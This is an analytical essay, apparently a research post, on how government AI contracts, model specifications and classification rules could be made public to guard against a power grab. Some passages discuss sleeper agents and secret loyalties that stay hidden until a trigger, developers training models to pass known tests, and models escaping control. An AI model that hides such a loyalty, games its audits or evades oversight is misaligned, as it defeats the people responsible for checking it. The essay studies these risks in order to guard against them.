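Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the four companies would develop AI workflows for key national security missions. Anthropic was already well established in this work. Anthropic's statement on the dispute lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude.

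In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all Defense Department contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar requirement for their contracts. The civilian requirement could matter as much as the military one, because most federal police officers work for civilian agencies.

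It is hard to tell how much the order changed for Anthropic. According to Tillipman, the company says its Pentagon contracts never included the two disputed uses. An appeals court, however, described terms that barred them. A contract that omits a use may leave room for argument about whether it is allowed, whereas one that forbids it should not. Outsiders would need the full text to know which kind of contract Anthropic had.

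On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

- **California.** In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Axios expected the government to appeal.
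- **Washington, D.C.** In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

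The designation upheld in Washington bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. An official told Vincent that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

The lawsuits also revealed facts that neither side had volunteered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation. The public learned how the contract worked in practice largely because the relationship collapsed, and there would be no such court record if the supplier had quietly accepted every request.

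The case may also discourage other suppliers from insisting on limits or publicising the Pentagon's demands. The judges in Washington found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, but suppliers now know that a dispute can lose them the government's business.

### OpenAI's excerpts

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the day the Pentagon designated Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published several of its clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use.

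The main clause of OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limits that followed mostly referred back to existing law and policy. For example, the system could not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy and could change it, but OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Tillipman objects that nobody can judge how that works without seeing the full agreement.

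Critics soon focused on data that the government buys. The published text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but did not mention location records or browsing histories bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cited a declassified intelligence report and statements by Senator Ron Wyden showing that the Pentagon had been buying such data for years.

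On 2 March, two days after the first excerpts appeared, OpenAI announced new language saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". The Pentagon understood this to cover deliberate tracking with purchased data. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to any formal legal review.

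This is the best evidence that publishing contract terms can change them. Outsiders identified a specific gap, and within days the parties tried to close it. The people who applied pressure had more immediate leverage than the voters in the accountability experiments, since employees could leave and customers could cancel.

The revision probably achieved less than its drafters suggested. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, because the government might describe information about Americans as a by-product of some other task. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers from commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the agreement's published text does not define "surveillance".

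OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the system without a new agreement, but it did not quote a clause that says this. Carson doubted that one existed, and Mulligan wrote that she did not feel obliged to share the contract language. Readers cannot settle such a question even from accurate excerpts, because an unpublished definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could change what the excerpts mean.

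The announced additions did not change the clause on domestic law enforcement, which matters more for a power grab. That clause bars the use of OpenAI's models in domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps federal troops out of policing, but the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy them against unrest in some circumstances. A president who sent troops against protesters under the Insurrection Act could argue that the contract allowed the troops to use OpenAI's models.

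### The May agreements and the documents The Intercept obtained

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It released almost nothing about the terms except that they permit "lawful operational use".

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had already asked Hegseth for details in March. In a second letter, dated 6 July, Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July, along with any changes proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms differed between companies and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. She also urged the seven companies other than OpenAI to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*,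 2026).

Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have published a reply. A letter from one senator has no legal force, and Warren's party does not control the committee. But her questions were good. If one supplier has accepted looser terms, an official planning an abuse can use that supplier's model, so seeing seven strict contracts out of eight would give little reassurance. Terms can also change after publication, so a useful rule would have to cover amendments.

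Journalists got more information by suing. Biddle describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted.

The documents show that, besides selling software, the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their frontier models perform and where the technology is heading, to comment on its AI strategy, and to join it in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and plans. This exchange may be sensible, but it means the executive branch can learn about new capabilities before legislators do.

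OpenAI's amendment of 27 February also allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI had already said that cleared engineers would help the government, but not that they might work so close to operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but this is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

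Even after the excerpts and the lawsuit, the public knows little about the terms that would matter most in a power grab.

| Term in OpenAI's classified agreement | Why it matters | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Limits what officials may ask the models to do | Excerpts that OpenAI chose |
| Access to logs | Determines who could reconstruct an abuse | No clause in the excerpts |
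| Suspension | Determines who could stop an abuse under way | OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach, but quoted no clause |
| Control of safeguards | Determines who can loosen the filters | OpenAI says it has full discretion, but quoted no clause |
| Embedded engineers | Puts possible witnesses close to the users | A clause that The Intercept obtained |
| System oversight | May specify who checks the Pentagon's use | The heading only |

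The FOIA release had a clear advantage over OpenAI's excerpts because OpenAI did not select the pages. But the government decided what to redact. The Pentagon and OpenAI also said that two documents, in which the military sought a model that would rarely refuse its requests, were drafts released by mistake. The process was also slow. The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, about six months after OpenAI signed its classified agreement and more than a year after the original four deals. By then the military had used AI from these companies in a war.

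### Objections to publishing contracts

The government redacted the documents on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, both of which can be legitimate. A contract might reveal which command relies on which model, or where a company's engineers are stationed, and an enemy could use either fact to choose a target. Even a clause on who can suspend the service is of some use to an attacker, because it reveals whose account to break into.

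These risks are much smaller for general terms. An enemy gains little from knowing that a contract forbids surveillance of Americans or requires officials to keep logs for five years. OpenAI published its main clauses within a day of the deal, apparently without harming any operation. The government released the clause on embedded engineers, which names types of command but not locations. It could publish the main agreement too and keep operational details in a classified annex. Someone outside the Pentagon would then need to check that officials had not moved the important limits into the annex.

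Companies can reasonably want to hide prices, unreleased products and their methods for adapting models. A list of forbidden uses is harder to justify as a trade secret, particularly for a company that advertises its red lines.

How publication would affect bargaining is less clear. The Pentagon may grant fewer concessions if they all become public, because the next supplier will ask for the same ones. Companies might also copy a rival that had accepted looser terms. However, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Secrecy currently favours the Pentagon, because it knows what every supplier agreed to while each supplier knows only its own deal. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Anthropic could have judged that pressure better if it had been able to read the agreements.

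A more basic objection is that the contract terms hardly matter. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government, which could buy unconstrained AI elsewhere, and that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. The Pentagon's later deals fit this argument. Tillipman adds that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is often the only party interpreting the law when the AI is used, while the supplier must wait months or years for a remedy. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and can only seek money afterwards.

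All of this weakens the case for relying on contracts as a safeguard more than it weakens the case for publishing them. Members of Congress who can see that a contract permits any lawful use know that they must write any further limits into law. If they believe that a supplier's red lines already impose those limits, they may not legislate.

### Why suppliers often cannot see how governments use their models

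Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had been used in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. This may well have been true. In April the company told an appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic said that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified networks, Newsday reported. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had accused it of trying to control military operations. But a false claim would have been risky, because the Pentagon runs these systems and could inspect them.

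This is compatible with the court's finding that Claude sometimes refused government requests. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, and the model will still refuse them on the classified network without anyone at the company monitoring it.

Zero-data-retention terms can have a similar effect even when the supplier runs the computers, because the supplier keeps no record of requests or answers. Governments have good reasons to want these terms, since an archive of military requests would be a valuable target for spies. A filter can still block a forbidden request as it arrives, but the supplier cannot look back a month later and notice that 200 harmless-looking questions about named individuals added up to a file on the president's opponents.

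OpenAI says its arrangement avoids much of this blindness because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and cleared staff are "in the loop". It claims this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, the arrangement is a much better safeguard than a written promise, because it could stop an abuse while it was happening. However, the published clauses do not specify whether OpenAI may keep logs or what its staff may do if they see something wrong. Tillipman also asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked a use that the government considered lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

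A supplier that could monitor every military request and switch off the service would be a check on a president, but its chief executive would also gain secret intelligence and leverage over the army. The Pentagon is therefore reasonable to worry that a supplier could disable its tools during an operation. It would be safer for the government to keep the logs of requests and for the contract to guarantee access for inspectors who answer to neither the company nor the officials using the model.

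## Publishing how government AI systems are meant to behave

When a supplier cannot see what officials ask of its model, the refusals it trained into the model may be the only limit at the time of the request. Once AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers, their refusals replace human ones, and the developer's behavioural specification sets out which requests they should refuse.

Forethought points out in its 2026 post that even an AI that is perfectly aligned in the usual sense would be catastrophic if it loyally served a person staging a coup. So someone has to decide whose orders a government system follows and which orders it refuses.

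In its 2025 coup paper, Forethought argues that users should always be shown a model's specification because the model might otherwise work against their interests without their knowing. A legislator who drafts questions to the president with a government AI assistant, for example, would want to know whether it reports to the president's staff. Publishing a redacted version would also inform people who deal with systems they did not choose, such as a police robot, and Forethought expects it to add pressure against specifications that would allow a coup.

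### Law-following AI

One proposal, known as law-following AI, is to train government AI to follow the law and not just instructions. Its appeal is that legislators would not have to agree on a new moral code for machines. But Forethought lists several open questions: which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action would probably break one, and in which settings the law should require them to be law-following.

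Choosing which laws a model should follow is awkward because spying often breaks the law of the country being spied on. An intelligence agency could not use a model that obeyed every country's laws, but a model that followed only the agency's internal rules would not protect against the agency's leaders.

Deciding who interprets the law is even harder. If the model accepts the opinion of the president's lawyers, the president can define his own limits, but if it relies on its own reading, the developer that trained it gains influence over the state. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they are slow, and a model that stopped work whenever someone filed a lawsuit would be easy to paralyse. A workable compromise might be for the model to obey court orders over any official's instructions, refuse a short list of acts whatever legal opinion it receives, and leave other disputes to the usual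 channels.

Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints beyond the law, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system therefore follows any legal instruction, which could include planting a secret loyalty in the next model. A law-following AI would also have done little to stop the incumbents in Zhu's study who gave their moves legal cover.

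A narrower rule would forbid government AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought concedes this is difficult to assess. According to the same post, a US executive order already requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A model could meet both requirements and still follow illegal instructions.

### What developers have published

As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have published a full specification for a model built for government.

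In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists red lines for all deployments, including that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. But it promises to be transparent about the important rules behind a model's behaviour only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The red lines also appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the instructions to the model begin, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI has promised than of what a military model will refuse. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerned government versions.

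OpenAI's most relevant commitment is in its July 2026 principles for national security work. It says it will not support using its technology to circumvent elections, oversight or audit requirements, and it names model behaviour specifications as one possible safeguard. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles cover OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon. The principles do not specify whether the model itself would refuse a forbidden request or whether OpenAI would have to notice and object. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to form something like case law, but it has only promised to share these precedents with "the company", not with the public.

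*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says it was written for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also says it was the first frontier company to provide custom models for national security customers. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic) advertises that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and says they had the same safety testing as the company's other models. Refusing less may only mean summarising a secret report that the public version would decline to handle, but outsiders cannot check.

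The limited scope also makes it hard to hold Anthropic to its constitution. *In Claude We Trust*, by the international lawyer Shany (2026), treats the reported use of Claude in US targeting decisions as a test of Anthropic's legal and ethical commitments. Readers cannot apply the constitution to that case without knowing whether it governed the model the military used.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The company intends the code to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code would not obviously cover other companies' models that Microsoft supplies to a government.

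*Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the draft includes absolute limits on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and forbids models to escape the control of authorised people. The rule on control is a sensible defence against rogue AI, but it gives no protection against an authorised person plotting a coup. It might even help that person, because the systems would have to remain under their control.

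Even less is known about the military-tuned models already in use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, Vincent reported. These comparisons don't show what the models refuse to do.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Military models probably refuse less than public ones. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. OpenAI's July principles, by contrast, allow some work on targeting.

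The Intercept obtained contract records under FOIA, including P00003, an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The work it listed for OpenAI included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of P00003.

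OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received were labeled as drafts. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

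Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account but later stopped responding. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text.

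OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Agencies can release the wrong file, and a false denial would be risky because the lawsuit could still produce the final contract. The Pentagon's denial is narrower because it covers only active contracts. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and the public still does not know what the two sides agreed to instead.

It is also unclear how dangerous the request was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant few or no safeguards. OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models.

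A specification that lists what a model must refuse would be much more informative than a target for how often it refuses. Suppose a military model receives a million requests, ten of which are orders to help detain legislators. A model that refused only those ten would be a useful safeguard, even though its refusal rate would be 0.001%. A model that obeyed all ten but refused 500 harmless questions about weapons would have a refusal rate 50 times higher and be far more dangerous.

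### Testing one clause

A rule might forbid a model to help anyone take or keep control of the government by force, fraud or defiance of a court, and state that no user, including the head of state, can override it. This would be better than a rule against helping to unseat an elected government, which is too broad because opposition parties try to do this at every election, and too narrow because it would not cover a president who loses and refuses to leave.

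Outsiders with access to the model could test the clause with requests on both sides of the line:

| Request | Correct response | What a wrong response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a lawful campaign to defeat the president | Help | The rule obstructs ordinary politics |
| Plan the detention of legislators before a vote | Refuse | The developer trained the rule poorly or not at all |
| The same plan, with a memo from the president's lawyers calling it legal | Refuse | The executive can define its own limits |
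| The same plan, split into twenty routine tasks | Refuse once the purpose is clear | The model misses patterns across requests |
| Plan for the opposition to seize the president by force | Refuse | The rule protects only one side |
| Plan an exercise to defend parliament against a coup | Help | The rule obstructs defenders |

The requests that the model should help with matter as much as those it should refuse. Forethought says it is hard to draw the line in a rule against coups, because a model that refuses too often is of little use. Officials would also have a good excuse to remove a rule that kept blocking legitimate work.

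If testers tried 300 varied forbidden requests and the model refused them all, they could be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than roughly 1% of similar requests. If the true rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, a plotter who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. That is worrying if he needs only a single attack plan, but it matters less if he needs thousands of robots to obey him at once. Dozens of logged refusals should also alert somebody.

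### When the model does not match its specification

Developers warn that a specification does not fully describe how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training process can cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

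OpenAI released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, to help measure these gaps. Outsiders can run them on public models, but a good result is weak evidence of how a separate version on a classified network behaves. The Model Spec also leaves out parts of the product, such as monitoring and filters, that affect what a user can do. Testers would therefore need the system as the government runs it, with the same filters and hidden instructions, and would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

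Nobody would write a secret loyalty into the specification. It is also harder to test for, because the model might behave perfectly until it received a particular signal. Forethought notes that researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. It recommends audits with full access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Even these audits might fail if the developer's technology is far ahead of the auditors'.

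A published specification would still help an auditor who found something odd. For example, if the training data taught a model to make exceptions for the chief executive, the company could not easily claim that this was an approved requirement when its public rules forbade such exceptions.

### What could stay secret

Publishing the rules has a drawback, because an enemy who knows when a system refuses can try to trigger a refusal. If drones hold their fire near hospitals, the enemy can put rocket launchers there. If a military model stops work when it receives a court order, the enemy can forge one.

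A domestic plotter could exploit the rules too. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. This is sensible for a chatbot, but in an army whose systems receive orders from two rival presidents, it could produce the situation Davidson described, in which a small secretly loyal force wins because other forces do nothing. Publishing the rules would reveal this weakness to a plotter, but it would also give legislators a chance to fix it before a crisis.

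As with contracts, the best compromise seems to be publishing the core prohibitions and keeping operational details secret. Targeting rules, filter settings and the proof a model needs before it accepts an order could stay classified but be open to legislators from several parties.

Officials might then hide an exception in the classified part. As a partial remedy, a government specification could give its published prohibitions the same status as the highest-level rules in OpenAI's specification, which no system message, developer or user can override. It could also state that nothing in the classified part overrides those prohibitions. Auditors with security clearance would need to confirm that the classified part contains no such exceptions.

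Forethought also wants several independent groups to test how well models follow their specifications. For a government model, the testers should write their own scenarios and keep them secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass the tests. They could publish the result for each core prohibition without releasing the scenarios, so that they can use them again in the next round.

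## Classification and secrecy law as barriers to disclosing government AI use

Suppose a reporter hears that the FBI has an AI tool that combines purchased location records with social media posts and ranks people by how likely they are to organise unrest. She asks for the contract, the agents' instructions for using the tool, the legal opinion supporting its use and the number of people it has assessed. This tool is hypothetical, but she would face real secrecy rules, which protect a president's preparations for a power grab as well as counterterrorism work.

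### How records become classified

A president can rewrite the main classification rules without Congress, because they come from an executive order. Barack Obama signed the current one, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify it.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
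3. It falls into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the capabilities of systems relating to national security.
4. The official reasonably expects its release to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The FBI would probably call its tool an intelligence method. The second condition also covers a behavioural specification that a supplier wrote for the FBI, but it generally doesn't cover a company's records of how it uses its own models.

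Most staff don't decide for themselves whether information should be classified. They follow a classification guide or copy the marking from the material they are using. The executive order on classification treats "generating in new form" as a kind of copying, so if an analyst gives a model classified material, any answer that draws on it is classified too. Many of the logs that could reveal an abuse are therefore secret as soon as the system creates them. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging, which could easily apply to the output of a tool that assembles files on people.

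If the official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the default period of secrecy is ten years, and it can be as long as 25 years. Even the default is longer than the eight years a president serves in two full terms.

### The ban on hiding lawbreaking

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. This ban depends on the official's motive, so even if the FBI's tool were illegal, officials could argue that they were protecting a sensitive method. The reporter would then have to prove otherwise without seeing the records.

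Officially, wrongful classification carries the same penalties as a leak, up to dismissal. But Leonard (2016), in *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security*, told Congress that he knew of nobody who had ever been punished for wrongful classification. Leonard used to direct the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system. He argued that officials classify when in doubt because they can get in trouble only for failing to classify something they should have.

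Prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, under the Espionage Act, partly over an agency document titled "What a Wonderful Success". The agency declassified the document during the case, and the prosecution failed. Leonard, a former head of the classification oversight office, filed a complaint seeking what would have been the first punishment for improper classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (2013) reports that his successor found no violation and said the classification was not a willful breach, although the order also penalises negligence. Leonard accepted that the original marking was probably a reflex. He objected mainly to officials' later decision to base a felony case on it, but the oversight office had no authority over prosecutors.

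An FBI analyst who thought the tool's records were wrongly classified could challenge the decision internally. The order provides for an impartial review, protection from retribution and a right of appeal to a panel of senior officials. But the president can change the panel's decisions and must approve the appointment of the oversight office's director. These safeguards could therefore all fail at once if the president is the plotter.

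Leonard also pointed out a constitutional problem with classifying a president's claims to new powers. Congress and the courts can limit such claims only if they know about them, so a president who classifies one may face no limit on it.

### The reporter's FOIA request

The reporter may wait a long time before an agency gives her a reason for refusing. FOIA normally gives agencies 20 working days to respond. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* describes an October 2025 lawsuit by the nonprofit Democracy Forward, which alleged that four agencies had missed the deadline on requests from June and July. The requests concerned the use of AI to write regulations, so the need to protect spies does not explain the delay.

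Once the FBI does respond, it has a different ground for withholding each record.

| Record | Likely ground for refusal | The reporter's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| How the tool ranks people | Exemption 1: classified matter | Officials did not classify it properly |
| The contract | Exemption 4: trade secrets and confidential business information | Limits on government use are not commercial secrets |
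| The legal opinion | Exemption 5: internal deliberations | The FBI adopted the opinion as its policy |
| Agents' instructions | Exemption 7(E): investigative techniques | The public already knows about the technique |

Exemption 1 looks promising for her because it covers only records that "are in fact properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* shows. A judge could therefore order the release of a record that officials had classified to hide a crime. But Leonard told Congress that courts often defer too much to the executive. The FBI could even classify the records after receiving her request, as long as a senior official took part and reviewed each document separately.

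Her other arguments are also hard to win. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that business information can be confidential under Exemption 4 without proof that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. In 2014 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion on the FBI's access to telephone records, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy.

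The FBI might also refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist. The reporter would then at least know that the bureau had not denied having them. But FOIA lets the bureau treat some records on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and international terrorism as not subject to the law while their existence is classified. Its reply could then look much like one from an office that had no records.

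British law protects information about intelligence agencies more strictly than American law does. The UK's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and other public bodies can withhold information about these agencies without considering the public interest. British law is more flexible about other national security information, because authorities must weigh the public interest in releasing it, which Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not require.

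### State secrets in court

Someone who believed the tool had targeted him could sue the FBI, but the government might then invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department must make the claim personally. A judge then decides whether to accept it, sometimes without reading the evidence, and may dismiss the whole case if arguing it would reveal secrets.

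The Supreme Court set out the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report, and the Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but no obvious secrets about the equipment on board. The families alleged fraud, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2005, accepting that the Air Force could have had a genuine security concern about details of the aircraft.

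A more recent case, *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), is closer to the imagined one. Muslims in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They argued that a surveillance statute required the judge to review the secret evidence privately instead of excluding it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute did not displace the state secrets privilege, but left open whether the government could use the privilege to end the case.

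### What the AI inventories list

A public list might have alerted the reporter to the tool. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, asks what problem each system addresses, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal information. For deployed uses it considers "high-impact", an agency must also answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals.

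The 2025 inventory of US federal AI uses came out on 14 April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), it covers 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about half of them in pilots or full operation. Among the uses it discloses, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security that support law enforcement.

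The inventory's completeness is uncertain. Published totals differ even for the previous year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757 uses for 2024, while CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133. NASA's total rose from about 18 to 425 in a year. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that overall growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, which would mean earlier inventories missed some existing systems. FedScoop also found that agencies differ widely in how they disclose high-impact uses.

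The largest gaps in the inventories are deliberate. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file them. Other agencies omit AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers intelligence, military command, weapons and classified systems. The FBI's tool would probably be missing for this reason, but the same software might be listed if the bureau used it only to investigate fraud. Agencies can also withhold uses that FOIA would exempt from disclosure, though not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

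Even if the FBI filled in OMB's form completely, the reporter would not learn all she needs from it, because it has no field for the legal authority behind a system, the number of people it affects or the official responsible for it.

### Rules for national security AI since June 2026

National security systems used to have their own AI rules. Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited some uses of AI and called for agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact ones. Inspectors could have used such a catalogue even if the public never saw it.

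Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), so the framework is no longer in force. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new memorandum for lacking a comparable framework to protect people's rights, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets it as part of a more cautious approach to frontier AI.

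The Constitution, statutes and the order on classification still apply. The new memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban would not obviously stop the reporter's tool if government lawyers had approved it, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system the military depends on. Companies would then be less able to stop an abuse, so outsiders would rely more on the government's records.

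The memorandum called for a governance policy with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September. The government does not appear to have published the policy, so outsiders cannot tell what agencies must now report or to whom.

### The evidence on overclassification

Official bodies have criticised excessive secrecy for decades. In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government classified too much and recommended that Congress put the basic rules into law. Congress has not done so. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that security rules encouraged overclassification and kept agencies from sharing information.

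Some of that commission's records remain classified against its wishes. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings. The president and congressional leaders appoint the board's members, and the board can only recommend releasing the records.

How much officials overclassify is harder to measure. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* puts the rate at 75% to 90%. Leonard reported that the government's appeals panel overruled agencies, at least in part, in 75% of cases between 1996 and 2015. But people who appeal are probably more likely to have a good case, and a partial reversal may release very little, so the panel's figure does not apply to secrets in general.

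A 2006 audit provides slightly better evidence. Agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records from public access at the National Archives, and auditors found that nearly a third of a sample of them did not clearly meet the standard for secrecy. These records were unusual too, because the public had already been able to read them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found faults in eight of nine classification guides. Some were only missing signatures or names, but three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgement.

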